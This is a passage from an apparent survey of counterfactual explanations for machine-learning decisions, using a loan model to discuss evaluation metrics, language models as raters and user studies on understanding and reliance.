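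Correctly predicting the model's output can also give a user false reassurance. One participant thought the network had labelled a beat "ventricular ectopic", one of the abnormal types, because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the output normal. The output did become normal, which made the participant more confident in the label. But another participant pointed out that ventricular ectopic beats usually have a broad spike. The test confirmed what the network responded to, but it didn't show that the response made medical sense. Before each edit to A's application, an officer should therefore write down both what they expect the model to do and what it ought to do.

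### Taking the model for the world

People can also mistake a counterfactual for evidence that the model is right. For example, they might conclude that A would be more likely to repay the new loan after lowering the debt ratio to 27. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts counterfactual explanations, which depend on correlations in the training data, with causal inference, which estimates how an intervention would change a real-world outcome.

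Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse what changes an AI system's prediction with what changes the real outcome. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors, including education, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. Some of these plausibly raise a salary, some are irrelevant, and some are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

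The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group didn't hear about any AI system. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third also got a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

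People who saw counterfactuals recommended the changes significantly more strongly than either of the other groups. The effect wasn't significant for education or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already recommended those changes strongly. People who saw counterfactuals didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise pay, not just about what goes with high pay.

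The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned half of the participants that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher pay doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations describe only those correlations. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the warning lowered the recommendations enough that they no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

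This is good evidence that a warning helps, but not that it removes the effect completely. The warning appeared on its own page and again before the questions, so a line of small print might help much less. Recommendations are also an indirect measure of causal beliefs, because some people may have treated the AI as an adviser. Still, a warning takes little effort to add. For A, the bank could use one to explain that 27 is the debt ratio at which the model's output changes, and that the bank hasn't tested whether lowering the ratio makes people more likely to repay.

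### Correcting the model

Once the bank has evidence that the model is wrong, it could change the weight by hand, because the loan model has only three weights. Larger models need retraining, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to do this using people's responses to explanations. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) deals with predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. If a text classifier relies on irrelevant words, the user marks them, and the method adds copies of the text to the training data with those words changed and the label kept the same. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes an alternative for neural networks, penalising the model during training for relying on the wrong features.

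*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactuals to find a classifier's flaws as well as to correct them. In one example, a classifier must recognise blond hair, but its training data contains few blond men, so it learns to rely partly on whether the person is a woman. A program changes a picture of a blond woman until the classifier's output is "not blond". Sometimes the result is a picture of a blond man. A teacher, who may be a person, sees that the hair is still blond. The picture is then added to the training data with the label "blond", and the classifier is retrained.

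The method's main advantage is that the teacher doesn't need to suspect the flaw in advance. The share of counterfactuals the teacher accepts also measures progress, which ordinary test data may not reveal because it often contains the same misleading pattern as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared this method with four others on scarce, strongly skewed image data and found that it improved accuracy on new kinds of cases most consistently. Both had worked on the method, so a comparison by other researchers would be more convincing.

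When users correct a model by relabelling cases, their mistakes go into the training data too. This is a small risk with hair colour, which anyone can see, but a serious one with loans. If the program removed A's missed payment and the model changed its output to "refer", no officer could tell from the form whether A had become more likely to repay. An officer who relabelled such cases would be training the model on their own opinion. The bank should therefore look for flaws where officers object, but rely on repayment records to decide what to change.

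## Scoring explanations by computation

A program can score an explanation without human ratings, using only the model, the application and the proposed counterfactual. Most comparisons of methods rely on computed scores because a program can score thousands of explanations.

### Validity, sparsity and proximity

An explanation is valid if the model, run on the changed input, gives the output claimed for it. Papers count this in two ways. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives a formula for a method that returns k counterfactuals x′ for an input x:

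validity = (number of distinct x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / k

Here f is the model, and any new output counts. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) counts a counterfactual only if it produces the target output, y*:

targeted validity = (number of x′ with f(x′) = y*) / (number of x′)

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output, and it has targeted validity if it changes the output to a specified one. These tests agree when a model has only two outputs. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that targeted validity is the harder test when there are more outputs, because only one of them passes.

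Sparsity and proximity measure how much a counterfactual changes the input. Sparsity is the number of features that change, and proximity is usually a scaled distance like the one Wachter and colleagues use. Despite the names, lower values are better for both.

The table shows scores for six possible changes for applicant A, who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 38 and one missed payment. The officer expected the model to approve this applicant. "Distance (spread)" uses the earlier scales of 20, 9 and 1, which reflect how much each feature varies among past applicants. "Distance (range)" divides by each feature's full range, which is 80, 60 and 5.

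| Changed application | Output | New output? | Expected output? | Features changed | Distance (spread) | Distance (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 62 | Refer | Yes | No | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Income 82 | Approve | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Debt ratio 27 | Approve | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Income 72, debt ratio 33 | Approve | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| No missed payment, debt ratio 35 | Approve | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
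| Income 100, no debt, no missed payment | Approve | Yes | Yes | 3 | 7.22 | 1.33 |

The income of 62 only leads to a referral, so it fails when the target is the output the officer expected. If any new output counts, it looks like the best explanation, because it is valid, changes one feature and is by far the smallest change. A method whose explanations always led to a referral would have a validity of 100% and a targeted validity of 0%.

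The closest approval again depends on the scale. It is the one with an income of 82 on one scale and the one with a debt ratio of 27 on the other.

The two kinds of validity are easy to confuse. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) defines a "label flip rate" that counts any new label, then treats it as the share of counterfactuals that reached the target label. Two of its three counterfactual datasets have more than two labels, so the flip rate could differ from that share. The problem also affects images. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that a generated image may end up in neither the original class nor the target class.

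If the user expected a number, a yes-or-no test is too strict. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average gap between the target number and the model's output for the counterfactual.

### Realism and importance

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, use sparsity, proximity and five other measures. One of these is closeness to the training data:

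closeness = average distance from x′ to its five nearest past cases

A low value means that the changed application resembles real ones. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* instead averages the distance to every past case with the target output. This average can penalise realistic cases. If approved applicants fall into two very different groups, a typical member of either group gets a poor score because it is far from the other group.

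The trust score compares distances to different outputs:

trust score = (distance to the nearest past cases of any other output) / (distance to the nearest past cases of the predicted output)

Each distance is an average over three cases. If A's counterfactual is 0.5 from the nearest approved applicants and 0.4 from the nearest referred ones, its trust score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so it looks more like a referral than an approval. Since the smallest change tends to land on the boundary, a counterfactual with good proximity will often have a mediocre trust score.

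The oracle score checks whether a second model agrees:

oracle score = P₁(y* | x′) × P₂(y* | x′)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the original model and a second model give to the target output. Multiplying them tends to penalize changes that exploit a quirk of one model, since those changes are less likely to work on another. But the product can be higher when the models disagree than when they agree. With two possible outputs, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.38, although the second model gives the other output a higher probability. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.60 give only 0.36, although both models give the target output the higher probability. The second model's probability also has no bearing on whether the explanation is true of the original model.

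Diversity applies to counterfactuals that change at least two features:

diversity = average of 1 − NMI over all pairs of changed features

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two features are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. DiCE's diversity measure instead compares whole counterfactuals with one another.

Finally, completeness measures overlap with the features that mattered most to the original output:

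completeness = (sum of |φᵢ| over changed features in the top five) / (sum of |φᵢ| over the top five)

φᵢ is the feature's SHAP value. Compared with the applicant who barely qualifies for approval, A's income contributes +0.5 to the score, the debt ratio −0.8 and the missed payment −0.8. Changing only the debt ratio has a completeness of 0.8/2.1, or 38%. Changing the debt ratio and the missed payment has 76%, and the perfect application in the last row of the table has 100%. Completeness therefore rewards the large changes that proximity and sparsity penalise.

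### Good averages that hide failures

Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on shared datasets and models. Most methods that explain single cases achieved perfect validity, so validity barely distinguished them. No method was best on every measure. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features, but both produced less realistic cases than PPCEF and CCHVAE. The benchmark kept only two classes from datasets that had more, so it couldn't detect methods that change the output to the wrong class.

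A method can also look good because the score leaves out the cases where it failed. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals survive a change to the model, and split the result into three rates:

end-to-end robustness = coverage × base validity × robustness

Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns an answer. Base validity is the share of those answers that work on the current model, and robustness is the share of valid answers that still work after the model changes. On a wine dataset, ROAR-LIME had a robustness of 93.1%, but only 72.8% of its answers worked on the current model, so its end-to-end robustness was 67.8%.

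Robustness also depended on how the model changed. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of one method's counterfactuals stayed valid after small random changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from a new random start. The most robust method, RobX, kept at least 99.4% valid in every test, but it required larger changes to the input.

### Checking the foil and the branch

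In these benchmarks, the researchers choose the target output. A system that responds to a user's expectation has to work out the target itself, so it needs two more checks. It must correctly judge whether the output matched the user's expectation and, if it didn't, identify the right foil, which is the output the user expected instead.

Both checks need a set of cases in which people recorded their expectation before seeing the output. If y* is the recorded expectation and ŷ is the system's guess, the scores are:

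branch accuracy for agreements = share of cases with f(x) = y* that the system treats as agreements

branch accuracy for disagreements = share of cases with f(x) ≠ y* that the system treats as disagreements

foil accuracy = share of cases with f(x) ≠ y* in which ŷ = y*

The two branch scores should be kept separate. If an officer agrees with the model on 80 of 100 applications, a system that never offers a counterfactual chooses the right branch 80% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues' exercise system, which always presents a disagreement, would score 100% on disagreements and 0% on agreements.

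Suppose a system notices 16 of the officer's 20 disagreements and guesses the right foil in 12 of those. It finds a counterfactual that reaches the guessed foil in 15 of the 16 cases, including 11 of the 12 where the guess was right. Its targeted validity is 94% when measured against its own guesses. The bank should care instead about how often the system reached the outcome the officer expected, which was in 11 of the 20 disagreements, or 55%.

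These checks show whether a system follows the two-part rule, but not whether the rule is good. A system could choose the contrastive branch correctly every time and still give people an explanation they don't want.

### Do the scores match people's ratings?

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether their seven measures predict what people think of an explanation. They trained classifiers on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with a single search method and chose 85 to cover a wide range of scores, with 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease.

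Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals presented as tables with the changes highlighted. They rated whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were closely related, so the researchers also averaged them into an overall quality score.

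Across all three datasets, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The pattern also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes, with correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 between several measures and the ratings. For obesity levels, more comprehensive explanations did better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 between several ratings and diversity, completeness and the trust score. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with any rating. A bank therefore can't assume that a measure that worked for mushrooms will work for loans.

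The direction of these preferences is less certain than the paper suggests. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The published averages appear to use the original scale, because understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which on a reversed scale would mean that people found the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also used the original scale, people preferred larger changes in the mushroom dataset and disliked explanations with high trust scores. Either way, the correlations are weak overall and differ between datasets.

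Combining the measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model and tested each model on explanations not used to train it. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Random forests did best, but their mean R² was −0.47, so even they usually did worse than guessing the average. The paper's detailed example is predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination there reached 0.33, though some of that is probably luck because so many combinations were tried.

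The poor predictions may partly reflect the small sample, because 25 to 30 explanations per dataset are few for a model with up to seven inputs. Within each dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any measure could predict their ratings. They were mostly lay people, and doctors might judge the heart disease explanations differently. The study used only one search method, which limits the variety of counterfactuals. It is good evidence that none of these measures can replace people's ratings, but it doesn't rule out modest relationships. Participants didn't report which output they had expected, so the study can't show whether the measures work better when an explanation addresses an output the participant didn't expect.

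Distance may predict preferences better if it reflects what each person finds difficult. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a bank had rejected their loan application and to choose between two ways of getting it approved. In a pilot with 20 people, they chose the option with the smaller plain distance about 64% of the time. The main study, with 41 people, used each person's earlier choices to estimate a weight wᵢ for every feature:

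weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

People preferred the option that was closer by their own weights to one chosen by unweighted distance 80% of the time. For A, a debt ratio of 27 is closer than an income of 82 on the range scale, but doubling the weight of debt reverses the order. Many participants also set limits, such as refusing any plan that required a pay rise above 20%. These weights and limits describe the effort of making a change, so they suit applicants better than officers.

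### What makes an explanation satisfying

People's ratings of specific qualities predict their satisfaction much better than computed scores do. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The researchers excluded ten people whose answers looked unreliable.

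Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, then fitted a formula to these ratings:

satisfaction ≈ 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability

One extra point for feasibility or trust goes with about a third of a point more satisfaction, if the other ratings stay the same. The formula accounts for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five qualities still account for 58%, and completeness becomes the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.41. Completeness here means how sufficient people found the explanation, not how much it overlapped with SHAP values.

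The 76% probably overstates how much these separate qualities matter. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. The small negative coefficient for understandability may come from the same overlap and is not a reason to write less clearly.

The "trust" rating measures whether people believe that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. The scenarios describe outcomes in the world, so a program cannot calculate the rating just by checking the model's output. In one scenario, a woman with a high-school education is told that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. People can doubt this claim even if the counterfactual is valid for the model.

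All 30 scenarios are about improving someone's situation, so feasibility may matter less to a loan officer who only wants to understand a decision.

### Language models as raters

Rating the 30 scenarios took people 42 minutes on average, so Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models could do this instead. They sorted people's average ratings into low, medium and high, and asked models to predict the category. GPT-4 was right up to 63% of the time without special training, compared with 33% for guessing. After training on most of the ratings, Llama 3 70B reached 85% accuracy on the held-out ratings, and 81% when all the test scenarios were new.

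On new scenarios, the trained model matched people's ratings of understandability and fairness every time, and of overall satisfaction 88% of the time. It did worse on feasibility (67%) and trust (50%), the two qualities that best predict satisfaction. Only six scenarios were new, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also trained models to copy the ratings of four individuals, and these matched three of them 87% to 90% of the time but the fourth only 66%. They warn that developers who optimise explanations for a model's ratings may raise those ratings instead of helping users.

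These models are now old, and newer ones may match people better. But *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* also found poor agreement when it compared three language models with 48 people. Both groups rated the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations written by full-size and compressed versions of the same models. The language models generally agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, especially for counterfactuals. The explanations differed little in quality, which made this a hard test. Even so, the result shows that language models can agree on a rating that people don't share.

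Task wording can also affect what a rating means. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model rate the completeness, feasibility and overall satisfaction of edited texts, using descriptions almost identical to CounterEval's. It also tells the model whether the edit changed the prediction, so the ratings may partly repeat the validity score.

Language models are more reliable on questions whose answers a program can check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations that 20 language models wrote for requests denied under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. The explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be turned down.

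Three language models rated samples of these explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that could lead to an approval from those that couldn't, with AUROC scores of 0.56 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When asked whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B had 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B had only 0.67.

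An explanation to applicant B that mentioned only the missed payments would have the same flaw as the housing explanation. A bank that can run its own model can detect this flaw with a program that tests whether changing the facts mentioned in a written explanation would alter the decision. It needs a language model only to identify those facts.

Even this test is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it mentions would work. Arunkumar V also used three small models to generate advice on exactly what to change, and applied that advice as written. This led to approval for 17% to 21% of the explanations, although 25% to 34% had passed the test.

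### What a score can establish

A metric can show that an explanation is true of the model and that the change it proposes is small on a stated scale. For A, anyone with access to the model can confirm that a debt ratio of 27 leads to approval, and a solver can prove that no smaller change on the range scale leads to approval.

None of these metrics can show that an explanation answers the user's question, even when the system has the right foil. Suppose two officers expected the model to approve A. One underestimated how much the model counts debt, and the other suspects that the missed payment is a clerical error. The explanation "The model would have approved A at a debt ratio of 27" gets the same scores for both officers, but it helps only the one who was wrong about debt. The other would learn more from being told that the model would have referred A without the missed payment on record,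 but that explanation fails targeted validity.

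## Testing explanations with people

To find out whether an explanation helped an officer, someone has to test it with people. The result depends heavily on whether they measure satisfaction, understanding or reliance. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation and how well they feel they understand the model. Understanding here means being able to predict what the model will do with a new or changed application. Reliance is following the model's output, which is good when the output is right and harmful when it is wrong.

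These outcomes often don't improve together. For example, a bank could introduce explanations that its officers like, and then find that the officers accept more of the model's mistakes than before.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Satisfaction is fairly easy to raise. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes an experiment with an AI that assessed the fat content of food. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26), trusted it more, and got more answers right (74% against 68%). Ratings and performance can rise together, but the paper's title is a warning against assuming that they will.

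The two diverged in four experiments on an app for drivers, each with 173 to 186 people. Participants read 16 cases, each with the app's verdict on whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit. Some saw counterfactual explanations, such as that the person would have been over the limit on an empty stomach. Others saw causal explanations, such as that the person was under the limit because of a full stomach. Half of the participants saw the same cases presented as coming from a chemical safety app, with measurements that meant little to them.

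In the first experiment, people rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. They then predicted the app's verdicts on 16 new cases equally well with either kind of explanation. They were right about 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, people decided what they would do themselves, such as whether they would drive. Counterfactuals did lead to more accurate decisions overall, but only because of the cases that were under the limit or safe. In the other cases, causal explanations worked better. In both situations the better explanation mentioned the bad outcome, so the mention of danger may have helped more than the counterfactual form.

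The last two experiments reversed every verdict, so the app was always wrong. People who had read 16 wrong verdicts about alcohol still predicted that the app would get new cases right, and matched its verdicts only 42% of the time. Their belief about what the app should do outweighed what they had seen it do, and neither kind of explanation changed this. None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so they can't show whether either kind helped people predict the app's verdicts at all.

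In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people to imagine that they had diabetes and needed to choose an insulin dose. A fictional system advised a higher or lower dose than usual, based on three facts about the day, such as the temperature or planned exercise. One group saw a rule with the threshold at which the advice would have changed, which is close to a counterfactual. Another saw two similar past days, one when the same advice had proved right and one when different advice had proved right. The third group got no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and picked the fact they thought had decided it.

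People who had seen rules were better at picking the deciding fact (p < 0.001), but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice (p = 0.264). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The task was also rather easy, since people without explanations picked the right fact nearly 70% of the time. The small groups and easy task don't explain the ratings as easily. People who had seen rules felt they understood the system better than those without explanations did, yet across all participants this feeling was practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

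Several participants told the researchers they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. The loan model shows a possible reason. An officer learns that the model would have approved applicant A, who has an income of 60 and one missed payment, at a debt ratio of 27. The next applicant also has one missed payment and a debt ratio of 27, but an income of 45. The officer might well predict an approval, but the score is −0.25 + 0.3 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.25, so the model refers the case. The counterfactual was true, but 27 was the threshold only for someone with A's other details.

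*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that participants generally read explanations correctly when they contained the answer they were looking for. When the answer wasn't there, participants rarely concluded that information was missing and instead filled the gap with plausible assumptions. Some took the direction of a counterfactual change as evidence of how the feature affects the output in general. Other explanations showed how the output for one applicant varied as one feature changed, and participants assumed that the trend would hold for other applicants.

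A single counterfactual doesn't show whether the same change would help other applicants. This seems to explain the weak results on prediction better than the idea that people ignore explanations.

### Ranges and sliders

One possible remedy is to give a range of values instead of a single one, which for A might be "a debt ratio between 21 and 27". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. One group got no explanation, and another got SHAP values. A third got a single counterfactual describing changes that would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000, and the fourth got ranges of values that would have done the same. The researchers chose the €50,000, so the counterfactuals didn't respond to what participants had expected.

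In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's estimates and, in some groups, explanations, and guessed the real prices. People who saw ranges came closer than people without explanations (p < 0.05), while the difference for people who saw a single counterfactual narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The differences between the kinds of explanation weren't significant, although the paper calls the ranges clearly superior.

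In the second part, participants guessed both the real price and the model's estimate for 20 more houses, without being shown the estimates. No group did better than the others at either task. The ranges apparently helped people adjust an estimate they could see, but didn't help them understand how the model produced it.

In the third part, participants chose for each house whether to leave the estimate to the model or make it themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often, except when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the model was probably sensible overall, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But they chose before seeing the model's estimate, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to an estimate that surprised them.

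Giving people control over the counterfactuals hasn't improved understanding either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five inputs, labelled only A to E. The students could open ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed settings for how readily each input changed. The computer varied these settings randomly for a second group. The third group controlled them with sliders and could also exclude inputs.

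| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-rated (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but they scored no better on the test, were more frustrated, and felt they understood the model less well. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that the fixed group had an illusion of understanding, but the sliders may also have made people notice how much they didn't know.

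All three groups had counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals help. The labels were also meaningless, so nobody began with an expectation that could affect what they learned. But sliders may be most useful to an officer who already has a suspicion and wants to check it, such as that the missed payment determined the outcome.

### Thirty disagreements

Reliance is harder to judge than understanding, because following the model more often can be an improvement or a mistake. Suppose officers disagree with a model about 30 applications, each of which they must either approve or decline. The model is right about 20 of them. With only two options, the officers are right about the other 10. After seeing the model's output and an explanation, they either switch to its answer or keep their own:

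correct decisions = 20 × (share switched when the model is right) + 10 × (share kept when the model is wrong)

| What the officers do | Switches, model right | Switches, model wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Switch 80% of the time regardless | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 18 |
| Always switch | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 20 |
| Switch 80% of the time when the model is right, 20% when it is wrong | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 24 |

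Officers who switch 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right, do worse than if they had always followed it. The officers in the last row do better than both the model and their own initial judgments, and they switch 18 times rather than 24. A study that measured success by how often officers switch would rank them below the officers who can't tell a right output from a wrong one.

Total accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an explanation makes officers switch to the model's answer in 80% of disagreements instead of 60%, whether or not the model is right. If the model is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, correct decisions rise from 16 to 18, although the officers are no better at spotting mistakes. If it is right in only 10, the same increase in switching lowers correct decisions from 14 to 12. Studies therefore need to report results separately for disagreements where the model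 was right and those where the officer was right.

In the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, another 45 people chose insulin doses with a system whose advice was right two-thirds of the time, after practising with feedback on their choices. People who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people who saw none, but they didn't make significantly more correct choices. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow even incorrect advice. That may well be true, but the analysis counted correct and incorrect advice together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from people following incorrect advice.

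### Surprise, trust and wrong outputs

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, separated right outputs from wrong ones. In their online study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability rating from an AI system. Three of the system's ratings were accurate, and three were 40% too low. After giving their own rating, participants reported whether the system's output matched their expectations and how much they trusted the system.

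Wrong outputs surprised people more than accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale) and lowered their trust (2.53 against 2.97). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, surprise accounted for practically all of the lost trust but less of the effect on behaviour. People's own ratings were about 12 points further from the wrong outputs than from the accurate ones, and surprise accounted for about 5 of those points.

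The finding fits the idea that people judge a system by comparing its output with their own expectation, but the evidence that surprise is the cause is weaker than it appears from the statistics. Participants reported surprise and trust together, after seeing the output and committing to their own rating, so both answers may partly express the same opinion of the output. The researchers had also preregistered a different explanation, based on how competent the system seemed, and made surprise the main one while writing the paper. Every error was a large underestimate, so the study provides little evidence about outputs that surprise people because the people are mistaken.

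Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the system's rating. For the wrong outputs, the researchers made these bars too negative as well, expecting this to expose the error. In one case, the chart showed the final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose grade was above average, which participants could have noticed by comparing the chart with the CV.

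The charts didn't make wrong outputs more surprising. People who saw them stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't (p = 0.003), while for accurate ratings the charts made no significant difference. The effect was probably small, roughly 3 points on the 100-point scale, judging by the correlation in the paper. The analysis was also exploratory, and the charts showed feature attributions, so counterfactuals might have a different effect. The charts also raised people's sense that they understood the system, from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that this feeling may be enough to make people follow an output, or that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

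### What people compare an explanation with

An accurate explanation may also fail to expose a mistake, because it describes the model and not the right answer. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) imagine an alien who doesn't understand human language and learns that the word "basketball" made a classifier label an article as sport. The alien can now predict the classifier better but can't tell whether the label is right. A person can notice a mistake only by comparing the explanation with something they already know about the task.

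Their experiment with 242 people tested how much this knowledge matters. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from two facts, age and education, along with a prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the facts. For some participants, the researchers replaced the names of the facts with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants, who couldn't check the predictions against what they knew, agreed with them 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the names.

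The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education and age both raise income and that education matters more. When the model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree and highlighted the degree, or a low income for an older person with little schooling and highlighted the schooling, these participants agreed 91% of the time. When the prediction was the same but the explanation highlighted age, in effect giving youth as the reason for a high income, agreement fell only to 84%. But when the prediction itself went against what their beliefs implied, they agreed just 22% to 25% of the time.

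Agreement with the model fell by 7 percentage points when an expected output came with a bad reason, and by more than 65 when the output was unexpected. This suggests that people who get the answer they expected hardly check the reasons, which is worrying for the first part of the two-part rule. However, the predictions and explanations were artificial, and a loan officer who is answerable for the decision might check more carefully.

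Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to people making this comparison. They recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone. Later, they thought aloud as they saw the same cases in a different order, with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was right about 10 of the 16.

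For half of the cases, the explanation used LIME to show how much each feature or word contributed to the AI's prediction. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers.

Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong intuition about the outcome; one participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Some disagreed with how the AI had used a feature. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable, most often when it had been wrong about both of the similar cases. People with weak intuitions tended to study the explanation, find nothing obviously wrong with it, and defer to the AI.

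The table shows the cases in which only one of the two, the AI or the participant working alone, had been right:

| Task and explanation | Final answer right when only the AI had been right | Final answer right when only the participant had been right |
|---|---|---|
| Income, feature weights | 12 of 17 (71%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Income, similar cases | 12 of 18 (67%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Profession, feature weights | 13 of 18 (72%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
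| Profession, similar cases | 14 of 24 (58%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

When shown feature weights, people abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had reached alone. People shown similar cases kept more of those answers, especially in the profession task, but corrected somewhat fewer of their mistakes when the AI was right. Similar cases also have an unfair advantage over most explanations because they include correct answers, which give information about the world as well as the model. An officer could get the same kind of help from seeing two similar past applicants and whether they repaid.

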